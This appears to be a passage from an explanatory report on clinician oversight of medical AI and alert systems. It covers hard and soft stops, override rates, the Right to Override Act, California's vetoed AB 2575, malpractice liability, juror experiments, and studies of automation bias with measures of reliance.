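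The hospital has to decide who hears about an override and whether that person has to agree to it. A message to the pharmacist afterwards leaves the decision with the doctor, but a phone call asking the doctor to reverse it is harder to ignore. Westchester Medical Center in New York used such calls to support a "soft stop", an alert that clinicians can override, against testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in patients who were taking laxatives. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* that for six months a physician contacted every clinician who ignored the alert and asked them to cancel the test.

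Until the disagreement is settled, the order can either wait or go ahead. A delay is almost harmless for a repeat cholesterol test but may be very harmful for an antibiotic. For some drugs, a sensible compromise is to release the first dose and hold the rest until a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

Finally, clinicians need a way to work without the tool, which may break down or prove unsafe. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, advises that overseers have the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. Staff also need a plan for the hours after it is turned off. A ward that has relied on a sepsis score for three years must know who will resume regular manual checks. The screen must also show that the score is off, or staff may take the absence of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

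### When a hard stop makes the patient wait

The near-hard stop that delayed an antibiotic, included in Bell and colleagues' review, comes from a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues began in 2006 and published in 2010. The trial is old and tested a written rule, not AI, but the investigators looked specifically for harm caused by the block. As Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, the team randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals to one of two arrangements for patients prescribed both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

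In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as usual. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Not reordering the drug is a measure of compliance, though, so a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success.

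That happened, or something close to it, to four of the 52 patients in the hard-stop group whose treatment triggered alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the preventive antibiotic they needed. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was sure the alert would work and did not want to deprive the control group of it.

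Strom and Schinnar leave open whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that about 300 of its patients a year still received the combination, sometimes with good reason, as with some patients who had HIV.

Hard stops have since become more common, as Powers, Shiffman and colleagues observed in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018). Newer studies confirm that they strongly affect behaviour. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54% and reminders 1%. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department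 Clinicians* describes an earlier project in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned for only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. The other 97% of repeats may have been unnecessary, or some doctors may have decided that a useful test was not worth a call.

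At Westchester, the soft stop did not lower the hospital's rate of *C. difficile* infections, even with a physician following up with those who ignored it. The rate fell after the hospital blocked the test altogether for patients on laxatives. That fall is weaker evidence of improved patient safety than it appears, because a hospital that tests fewer patients can report fewer infections without preventing any. US hospitals must report every new positive test and face financial penalties for high rates. Sonia and colleagues do not say whether the block led doctors to miss real infections.

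These studies support hard stops where the blocked action is nearly always wrong and a short delay does little harm. A repeated laboratory test usually meets both conditions. Even a short delay to an urgent antibiotic can be harmful, so a hard stop on one is defensible only if someone who can release the drug answers the phone within minutes, day or night.

### What override rates can and cannot show

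Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override alerts, but a high count does not necessarily mean poor judgement. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers then examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other overrides put patients at risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure and heart damage. The sample does not show how often other prescribers' overrides were appropriate.

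Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians who override 90% of alerts may therefore be exercising excellent or very poor judgement.

A high override rate may be due to a faulty alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal thoughts that nurses received because a diagnosis such as depression was on the patient's problem list, even if the patient had come into hospital for something else. The alert also gave nurses no action to take. A low rate can mean the tool is accurate, but it can also come from automation bias, a shortage of time or fear of punishment. If naviHealth's case managers had all met their 1% target,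 their figures would have shown almost perfect agreement with the algorithm.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts regardless of their importance because they have seen too many irrelevant ones. Researchers seldom measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue measurably, and it just counted alerts. Only three gave the share of overrides that were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend identifying fatigue by a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

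They also suggest comparing how often clinicians dismiss each type of alert. If the rates are all similarly high, fatigue is a plausible cause and more specific alerts may help. If clinicians accept some types and reject others, they are still distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly. Showing more clearly how severe the danger is might then help more than making the alerts more specific, which could remove warnings that patients need.

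Case review can show whether a clinician was right to override given what they could have known at the time, which the override rate cannot. Reviewers should see only the information available then, not how the patient fared, since a reasonable decision can end badly. They should also examine a sample of accepted recommendations, because override figures leave out cases where a clinician followed wrong advice. Reviewers in the 23 studies agreed well, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

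### Harms that one reviewer cannot see

Some critics doubt that better conditions for individual clinicians will be enough. In a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026 and presented by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They argue in part that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints turn reviews into cursory approvals, a problem that more time and firmer authority could partly address.

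AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale. Even a clinician who meets all four conditions for overriding it may not detect, when working alone, harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose a tool underestimates the risk of heart disease in older immigrant women. A doctor who sees one such patient may correct her surprisingly low score, but only someone who compares scores and outcomes across thousands of patients can discover the pattern.

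Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving community-owned bodies the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They argue for these remedies from social and political theory and do not test them. Suspending a system would also take it away from patients it serves well.

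The viewpoint also warns against relying on constant human review in low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians care for very large numbers of patients with little time and few diagnostic resources. It says this is unrealistic there and may add risk. If a clinician responsible for a hundred patients a day must approve every output, they have less time to examine patients.

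## Protection from punishment and blame

Clinicians may be blamed whether they follow an AI recommendation or override it. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer will ask why the doctor missed the mistake. If the doctor overrides a correct one, the lawyer can show the jury that the AI gave the right answer. Assembly member Liz Ortega gave this double bind as a reason for AB 2575, her 2026 bill on overrides, according to the California Assembly. She argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be wrong or biased, and that they risk legal and professional blame when they follow a recommendation that fails.

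Hindsight can also make a doctor's overrides look worse than they were. Suppose a doctor examines ten patients flagged for sepsis, decides none has it, and is right about nine. Nobody writes an incident report about the nine, who avoided antibiotics they didn't need. The tenth becomes seriously ill, and the record shows that the doctor dismissed the alert. Most alerts from a tool like the Epic sepsis model are false alarms, so even a doctor with good judgement will have a few such cases over the years.

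Doctors need separate protections against punishment by their employer and liability to patients. A hospital can promise not to discipline doctors for overriding AI, but patients could still sue.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025; S. 2997), on 9 October 2025. It covers decisions that go against the output of AI decision support, which it defines to include software based on clinical guidelines as well as software trained on data. It could therefore cover the rule-based drug alerts that may fall outside AB 1979. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions and has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

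The bill would require every employer that uses such software to adopt and follow a policy on overrides. The policy must ensure that outputs do not replace a professional's independent judgement, and must let the professional override them in a timely manner. An override qualifies if the professional judged at the time that it was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. A sincere decision that turns out badly therefore still qualifies if it was within the professional's scope of practice. Employers must also tell staff which AI tools are in use, train them, and give them a way to report wrong or biased outputs.

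Each employer would also need a committee on its decision support, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would meet at least quarterly and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review the suggestions but could reject all of them, so the committee could not stop a hospital from buying a tool or make it turn one off. It would still give nurses a place to report useless alerts.

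The ban on punishment covers dismissal, suspension, demotion, disciplinary action, retaliatory investigations, heavier work schedules, lost pay or promotion, reassignment, poor performance reviews and the loss of admitting privileges, which let a doctor treat patients at a hospital without being its employee. It also covers any other change that leaves the clinician materially worse off. If the endocrinologist in the thyroid example received a poor review for rejecting the flag, they would have a claim.

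The ban would also protect professionals who decide coverage for insurers. If a licensed case manager at naviHealth lost her job because her patients stayed longer than the algorithm projected, she could argue that the company had punished her for overriding the algorithm.

The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation of the ban, and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue in federal court for up to three times their losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each punishment. The additional amount would be $10,000 to $100,000 if the employer retaliated against someone for complaining or exercising a right under the Act. The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies and committees.

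These penalties are far stronger than anything in AB 1979, but they address only part of the double bind. The bill that contains them protects clinicians who override the software, but not those who follow a hospital-approved tool that proves wrong. It also expressly leaves patients free to sue over an override. Because the bill would leave union contracts in force, a union could still bargain to protect clinicians who follow an approved tool.

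### Who may see override data

Override data are records of which clinicians followed or departed from the software's outputs. S. 2997 would require employers to prohibit sharing these data when they concern a particular clinician or a group whose members could reasonably be identified. Employers could still collect the data and use them to study how well the AI performs.

Managers who can see each doctor's override rate may be tempted to rank doctors by it, and a doctor who knows this has a reason to accept more recommendations. The ranking would also be unfair, because override rates are a poor guide to judgement. Reviewers can judge individual overrides without knowing who made them, but if one doctor keeps dismissing serious warnings unread, somebody has to find out who that doctor is.

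The bill does not define sharing, so it is unclear whether a hospital's IT department would break the rule by sending a doctor's log to the head of medicine. A narrower rule might work better. It could let a committee of fellow clinicians see names but bar managers from using override rates to set pay, schedules or performance ratings.

The ban has two exceptions. An employer may share the data when telling a patient about a decision in their care, and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any other violation of law. A patient's lawyer might therefore obtain records that the hospital's own quality committee could not see.

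A general California employment law, SB 947, will limit one possible use of such data from 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. As Holland & Knight explain, a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or the employee's work. A hospital could not suspend a nurse merely because a program had scored her overrides as unusual, but it could if a supervisor had also examined her cases and found fault with them.

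### California's AB 2575

Ortega's bill addressed both sides of the double bind. The version of 18 June 2026, in the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), would have forbidden employers to retaliate against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on a CDS output. A nurse would have had the same protection whether they followed a sepsis alert or rejected it, and could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law.

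The bill also dealt with lawsuits by patients, which S. 2997 leaves alone.

| | S. 2997 (federal, not passed) | AB 2575 (California, June 2026 text, vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct protected from the employer | Overriding | Overriding or relying on the output |
| Forbidden reason for punishment | "Because" of an override | "Based solely on" the override or reliance |
| Where the clinician can go | Department of Labor or a federal court | Labor Commissioner |
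| Override data | No sharing about identifiable clinicians, with exceptions | No rule |
| Patients' lawsuits | Malpractice claims unaffected | One defence closed to developers and deployers |

The word "solely" would have made the California protection easy to avoid. If a nurse rejected a sepsis alert and also arrived late twice that month, a hospital that suspended her could cite the lateness, and the override would no longer be the sole reason.

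S. 2997 would make that defence much harder in complaints to the Department of Labor, because it borrows its burden of proof from the federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that law, workers need only show that their protected conduct contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. The hospital would need to show, for example, that it suspends other nurses who are late twice.

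The word "solely" was added to the California bill as a concession after opponents complained that the bill was too broad. In April the Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments, which Ortega accepted. The one that added "solely" also made clear that workers still had to meet the standard of care. Others removed a ban on using technology to replace or limit professional judgement, and a declaration that workers should not suffer for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. The June amendments dropped the notice telling staff that they may override the software. Hospitals would instead have had to give a list of their tools, and information about each one, to clinicians who asked.

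### The case for the bill and the case against it

The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored AB 2575. The nurses argued that hospitals were adopting AI quickly while state law did little to protect professional judgement or establish who is responsible for harm. The federation emphasised that clinicians cannot properly evaluate a score without knowing how the software produced it or where it tends to fail. When the legislature passed the bill, National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would also stop developers and hospitals from scapegoating the workers who used their tools.

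Hospitals denied that clinicians needed the protection. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) asserts that clinicians already hold full authority over care decisions. That may be formally true, but naviHealth's targets show that formal authority can have little effect in practice. NaviHealth works for insurers, however, and the nurses' letter to the committee included no comparable documents from California hospitals.

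The hospitals had a better argument about careless overrides. David Simon, a senior vice president of the California Hospital Association, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The association's *Bill Tracker* also describes the bill as prohibiting adverse action against the worker even when a patient is harmed.

The June text does not go that far, because it preserves the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. Suppose a doctor dismisses an allergy alert without opening the patient's chart, and the patient has a severe reaction. The hospital could discipline the doctor for failing to check the chart. The doctor could reply that their only error was dismissing the alert, so the discipline rested solely on the override. The hospital should win, but it might have to defend itself against a complaint first, and some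 hospitals would probably not discipline anyone in doubtful cases to avoid a complaint.

The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, also opposed the bill, although the bill would have protected doctors who work for hospitals. In a joint letter with hospitals and other groups, the association warned of "perverse liability incentives" and weaker oversight of clinical quality. Many doctors own practices, where they are the employer and choose the software, so the bill would have imposed duties on them as well as protecting them.

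Licensing boards could still have disciplined a doctor for a negligent override, because the ban on retaliation applied only to employers. But boards rely partly on information from hospitals, which California requires to report certain disciplinary actions against doctors. If hospitals became reluctant to discipline anyone over an override, the boards might hear about fewer dangerous doctors.

### Newsom's veto

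Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, his reasons for the veto were that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. The first objection is awkward for the bill's opponents, since the legislature had added "solely" to try to address their concerns.

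The second objection has some merit. A hospital accused of retaliation would usually answer that the clinician had given poor care, and the commissioner would have to decide whether that was true. S. 2997 partly avoids this problem because it protects any override that the clinician judged appropriate, whether or not it was. The Department of Labor would then assess the clinician's honesty more than the medicine, but the law would also protect some bad decisions. California could instead keep the stricter standard and have a panel of clinicians advise the commissioner.

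Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, points out that Newsom's veto message gives no reason for rejecting the provision on patients' lawsuits. But he commended the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to the subject, so a revised version is possible.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions pressed Newsom to sign nine bills on AI and he signed seven. AB 2575 was one of the two he did not sign. National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI.

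The veto left existing law in place. California's Health and Safety Code already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who report concerns about patient safety. This gives some protection to a nurse who reports a dangerous alert, but possibly none to one who dismisses the alert without reporting it. Many overrides on a busy ward happen that way.

### When the doctor's mistake becomes the developer's defence

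Suppose a dosing tool recommends ten times the right dose, a tired doctor accepts it, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer, the hospital and the doctor. The developer may argue that the doctor's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that frees whoever acted earlier from liability. If the court agrees, the developer pays nothing, even if its software was badly flawed.

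AB 2575 would have taken this defence away from anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool. It would have complemented AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Mondaq, *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*). A developer in California can therefore no longer blame the AI system, but because AB 2575 was vetoed, it can still try to put all the blame on the doctor.

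AB 2575 would not have shielded the doctor from blame. Defendants could still have disputed what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and presented evidence of comparative fault, which lets a jury divide responsibility among the parties. In the dosing case, a jury might assign 60% of the fault to the developer, 15% to the hospital and 25% to the doctor, or it might assign 80% to the doctor. The bill ruled out only the argument that everyone else bore no fault because the doctor failed to override the AI.

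The defence may often fail even without such a law. Courts generally treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee. Developers and hospitals know that busy clinicians tend to accept automated advice, and each new study of automation bias makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen this. A statute would still save patients from having to argue the point in every case.

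NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 AMA delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The policy also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

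Making vendors pay for defects is reasonable when the doctor had no way to spot the defect. Protecting doctors every time they reject the software's advice is riskier. If a doctor carelessly rejected a correct warning, the vendor would owe nothing because the software had no defect, so the injured patient might have nobody to sue. Rejecting the advice would also become the safest legal choice, even when the software is known to be more accurate than the doctor's own judgement. A law that protected only reasonable refusals would avoid both problems, though a court would still have to decide what was reasonable.

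### How potential jurors judge overrides

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, so doctors have reason to care how ordinary people view an override. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the first experiment on this and reported it in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave about 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

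When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care had no similar advantage over those who accepted it. Participants seemed to favour doctors both for giving standard care and for following the AI's advice, and a doctor who rejected unusual advice did only the first.

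In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

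| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found the problem, but often raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists fared clearly worse when they had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. When the AI had made the same mistake as they had, they fared little or no better than if they had used no AI. Information about false alarms removed the disadvantage of having disagreed with a correct AI in the brain bleed case, but made much less difference in the cancer case.

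Participants in both experiments decided alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers consider what a jury might do when they settle. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but the differences between the groups are a reasonable guide to which facts make a doctor look worse.

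For the endocrinologist assessing the thyroid nodule, they suggest that overriding the software is legally riskier than accepting its flag. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, a jury will learn that the endocrinologist dismissed the software's flag. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag and the biopsy finds nothing, the patient has had an unpleasant and unnecessary procedure but will probably have less reason to sue. A doctor who mainly wanted to avoid a lawsuit would order the biopsy, even if they were fairly sure that the nodule was a harmless cyst.

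Neither S. 2997 nor AB 2575 would remove that incentive, because both leave the doctor open to a malpractice claim. The hospital could reduce the incentive by measuring how often the tool is wrong on its own patients. If seven in ten of the tool's "highly suspicious" flags turned out to be benign, the endocrinologist could present that figure in court, along with a note of the features that made the nodule look like a cyst. The results in the cancer case suggest this would help only somewhat.

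### Does the human in the loop protect the developer?

The juror experiments lend some support to Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument in *The BMJ* that relying on a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. A developer can describe its product as advice and point out that a doctor made the decision, much as UnitedHealth called nH Predict merely a guide. The developer then has less reason to pay for better testing, because others bear part of the cost of the product's errors.

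A defender of the clinician's role can reply that making one party more responsible need not make another less so. A court can hold the developer, the hospital and the doctor liable in the same case, each for their own mistakes. The endocrinologist also has information that the developer lacks, because she can examine the patient's neck, compare the nodule with an older scan and ask about family history. Doctors who bore no responsibility for accepting the flag would have less reason to make these checks, which help protect patients.

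That reply works only if the doctor could realistically have caught the mistake. An endocrinologist who had twenty minutes and an older scan showing the same harmless cyst should be held responsible for approving a needless operation. If the endocrinologist had only four minutes and no explanation of the flag, much of the responsibility belongs to the hospital that set the schedule and the developer that hid the reasons. Comparative fault already allows a jury to divide the blame this way, but a successful superseding-cause defence would clear the developer and the hospital of all of it.

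## What independent judgement is and how AI advice changes it

Blaming a doctor for accepting an AI system's mistake is fair only if the doctor could have judged the case without the system. A clinician's judgement is independent only if they weighed the patient's evidence and could have reached the same conclusion whatever the AI recommended. A doctor who orders a biopsy for every nodule is unaffected by the software but does not weigh the evidence. A doctor who studies each scan carefully but would have sided with the software whatever it displayed has weighed the evidence, but their conclusion still depends on the software.

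### Agreement, awareness and error

A clinician can agree with an AI system and still have judged independently. For example, a radiologist might find a fracture before opening the AI's output and seeing the same fracture marked. A clinician who dismisses every alert out of habit is not exercising judgement, even though they disagree with the system each time.

Clinicians can judge independently even after seeing the AI's advice. Doctors have always read referral letters that suggest a diagnosis, and a good surgeon who reads "appendicitis?" still examines the abdomen and may conclude that the pain comes from an ovary. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own makes independence easier to prove but doesn't guarantee it, because a tired doctor may still copy yesterday's diagnosis from the chart.

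Independent judgement does not guarantee a correct answer, and doctors can also reach one by copying the AI's advice without judging the case themselves. Patients mostly need the right answer, so the value of independent judgement depends largely on how often it catches mistakes that would otherwise reach them.

### When the clinician reads the AI's answer first

Suppose the endocrinologist in the thyroid example sees "highly suspicious" on the screen, then notices that part of the nodule's edge is irregular and orders a biopsy. Her reason is true of the image, but that does not make her judgement independent. Many nodules have some features that suggest cancer and others that suggest a harmless cyst, so someone looking for suspicious features will often find one.

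A better test is to imagine the same image with "benign" on the screen. If she would still have ordered the biopsy, the judgement was hers. If she would instead have noticed the smooth part of the edge and sent the patient home, she was following the label and found her reasons afterwards.

The test is harder to apply when the software draws attention to something real. Suppose it puts a box around tiny bright specks that the endocrinologist had overlooked and that may be calcium deposits associated with cancer. She checks that they are there and orders a biopsy. She would have missed the specks without the software, but they are her reason for the biopsy, and she would have ordered it even if the software had labelled the nodule benign. Her judgement is still independent, because the software added to her evidence and she weighed that evidence herself.

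If a clinician can't interpret an image and follows the AI tool's flag because the tool is right nine times in ten at her hospital, she is judging the tool rather than the nodule. Her decision may still be sensible, and even the best one for the patient.

Nobody can run this test on a single patient, because the endocrinologist cannot unsee the flag. Asking her whether it influenced her is unlikely to settle the matter. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students who worked with a chatbot did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence. Researchers can get closer to an answer by showing different advice to similar doctors, or by recording what doctors think before and after they see the advice.

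### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. The idea predates today's medical AI. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research in which Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It also describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular rhythm in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners as a result.

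The bias can also lead a clinician to do nothing. A doctor who doesn't examine a feverish patient because the sepsis score is low relies on the software as much as one who treats a healthy patient because the score is high. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that readers' accuracy on mammograms fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, as well as when it made a wrong suggestion.

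The evidence on wrong suggestions comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), one of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

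| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the radiologists read no mammograms without a suggestion, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The first ten mammograms also all came with correct suggestions, which may have made the radiologists trust the supposed AI more than they would trust a tool they had seen fail.

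Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

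Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

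Only half the cases in the second group contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the errors led physicians away from diagnoses they would have made alone or whether those physicians merely missed out on help that the others received. Only the first would show that the advice had displaced their own judgement.

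Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would unaided. This happened with the biased model in the 2023 chest X-ray experiment cited in support of AB 1979. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in a simulation with 223 health professionals.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors first answered without AI, then after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved significantly, while the specialists did not. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve, and some did worse.

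Doctors treating real patients may defer less to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by physicians who had a language model's report on the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a few doctors who each dropped a correct diagnosis to match the report would hardly change the overall pattern.

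### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To tell whether advice displaced a correct judgement, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing it. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates based on this initial judgement. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right, while relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong.

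RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the clinician kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A low RAIR means people often reject correct advice (under-reliance), and a low RSR means they often accept incorrect advice (over-reliance).

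Suppose two doctors each decide whether 100 nodules need a biopsy, first alone and then with the AI's answer. The numbers are invented.

| First answers | Cases | Doctor A ends up agreeing with the AI | Doctor B ends up agreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong, AI wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
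| All cases | 100 | 89 | 89 |

Doctor A accepted the AI's correction in 15 of 20 cases, a RAIR of 75%, and kept 6 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicted, an RSR of 60%. Doctor B accepted 9 of 20 corrections, a RAIR of 45%, and gave up all 10 right answers that the AI contradicted, an RSR of zero. Each doctor was right about 70 nodules at first. After the AI's advice, Doctor A was right about 81 and Doctor B about 69.

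A hospital that measured only agreement with the AI would see 89% for both doctors and could not tell that only one had benefited from it. In 70 of those 89 cases, each doctor had reached the AI's answer before seeing it, so agreement in those cases can't be used to judge how the advice affected them.

An experiment with simulated patients shows how large this background agreement can be. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 voice consultations held by 13 Spanish family doctors. An AI assistant analysed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong and the doctor could see it, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the doctor couldn't see it, the two still matched 38.8% of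 the time, presumably because the same symptoms had misled both the doctor and the AI. The 17-point difference might reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

The two rates also show whether a doctor can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who switches to the AI's answer in a random 70% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 70% and an RSR of about 30%. The rates add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to the quality of the advice. Doctor A's rates add up to 135%, which shows some ability to tell the difference, while Doctor B's add up to 45%, which is worse than guessing.

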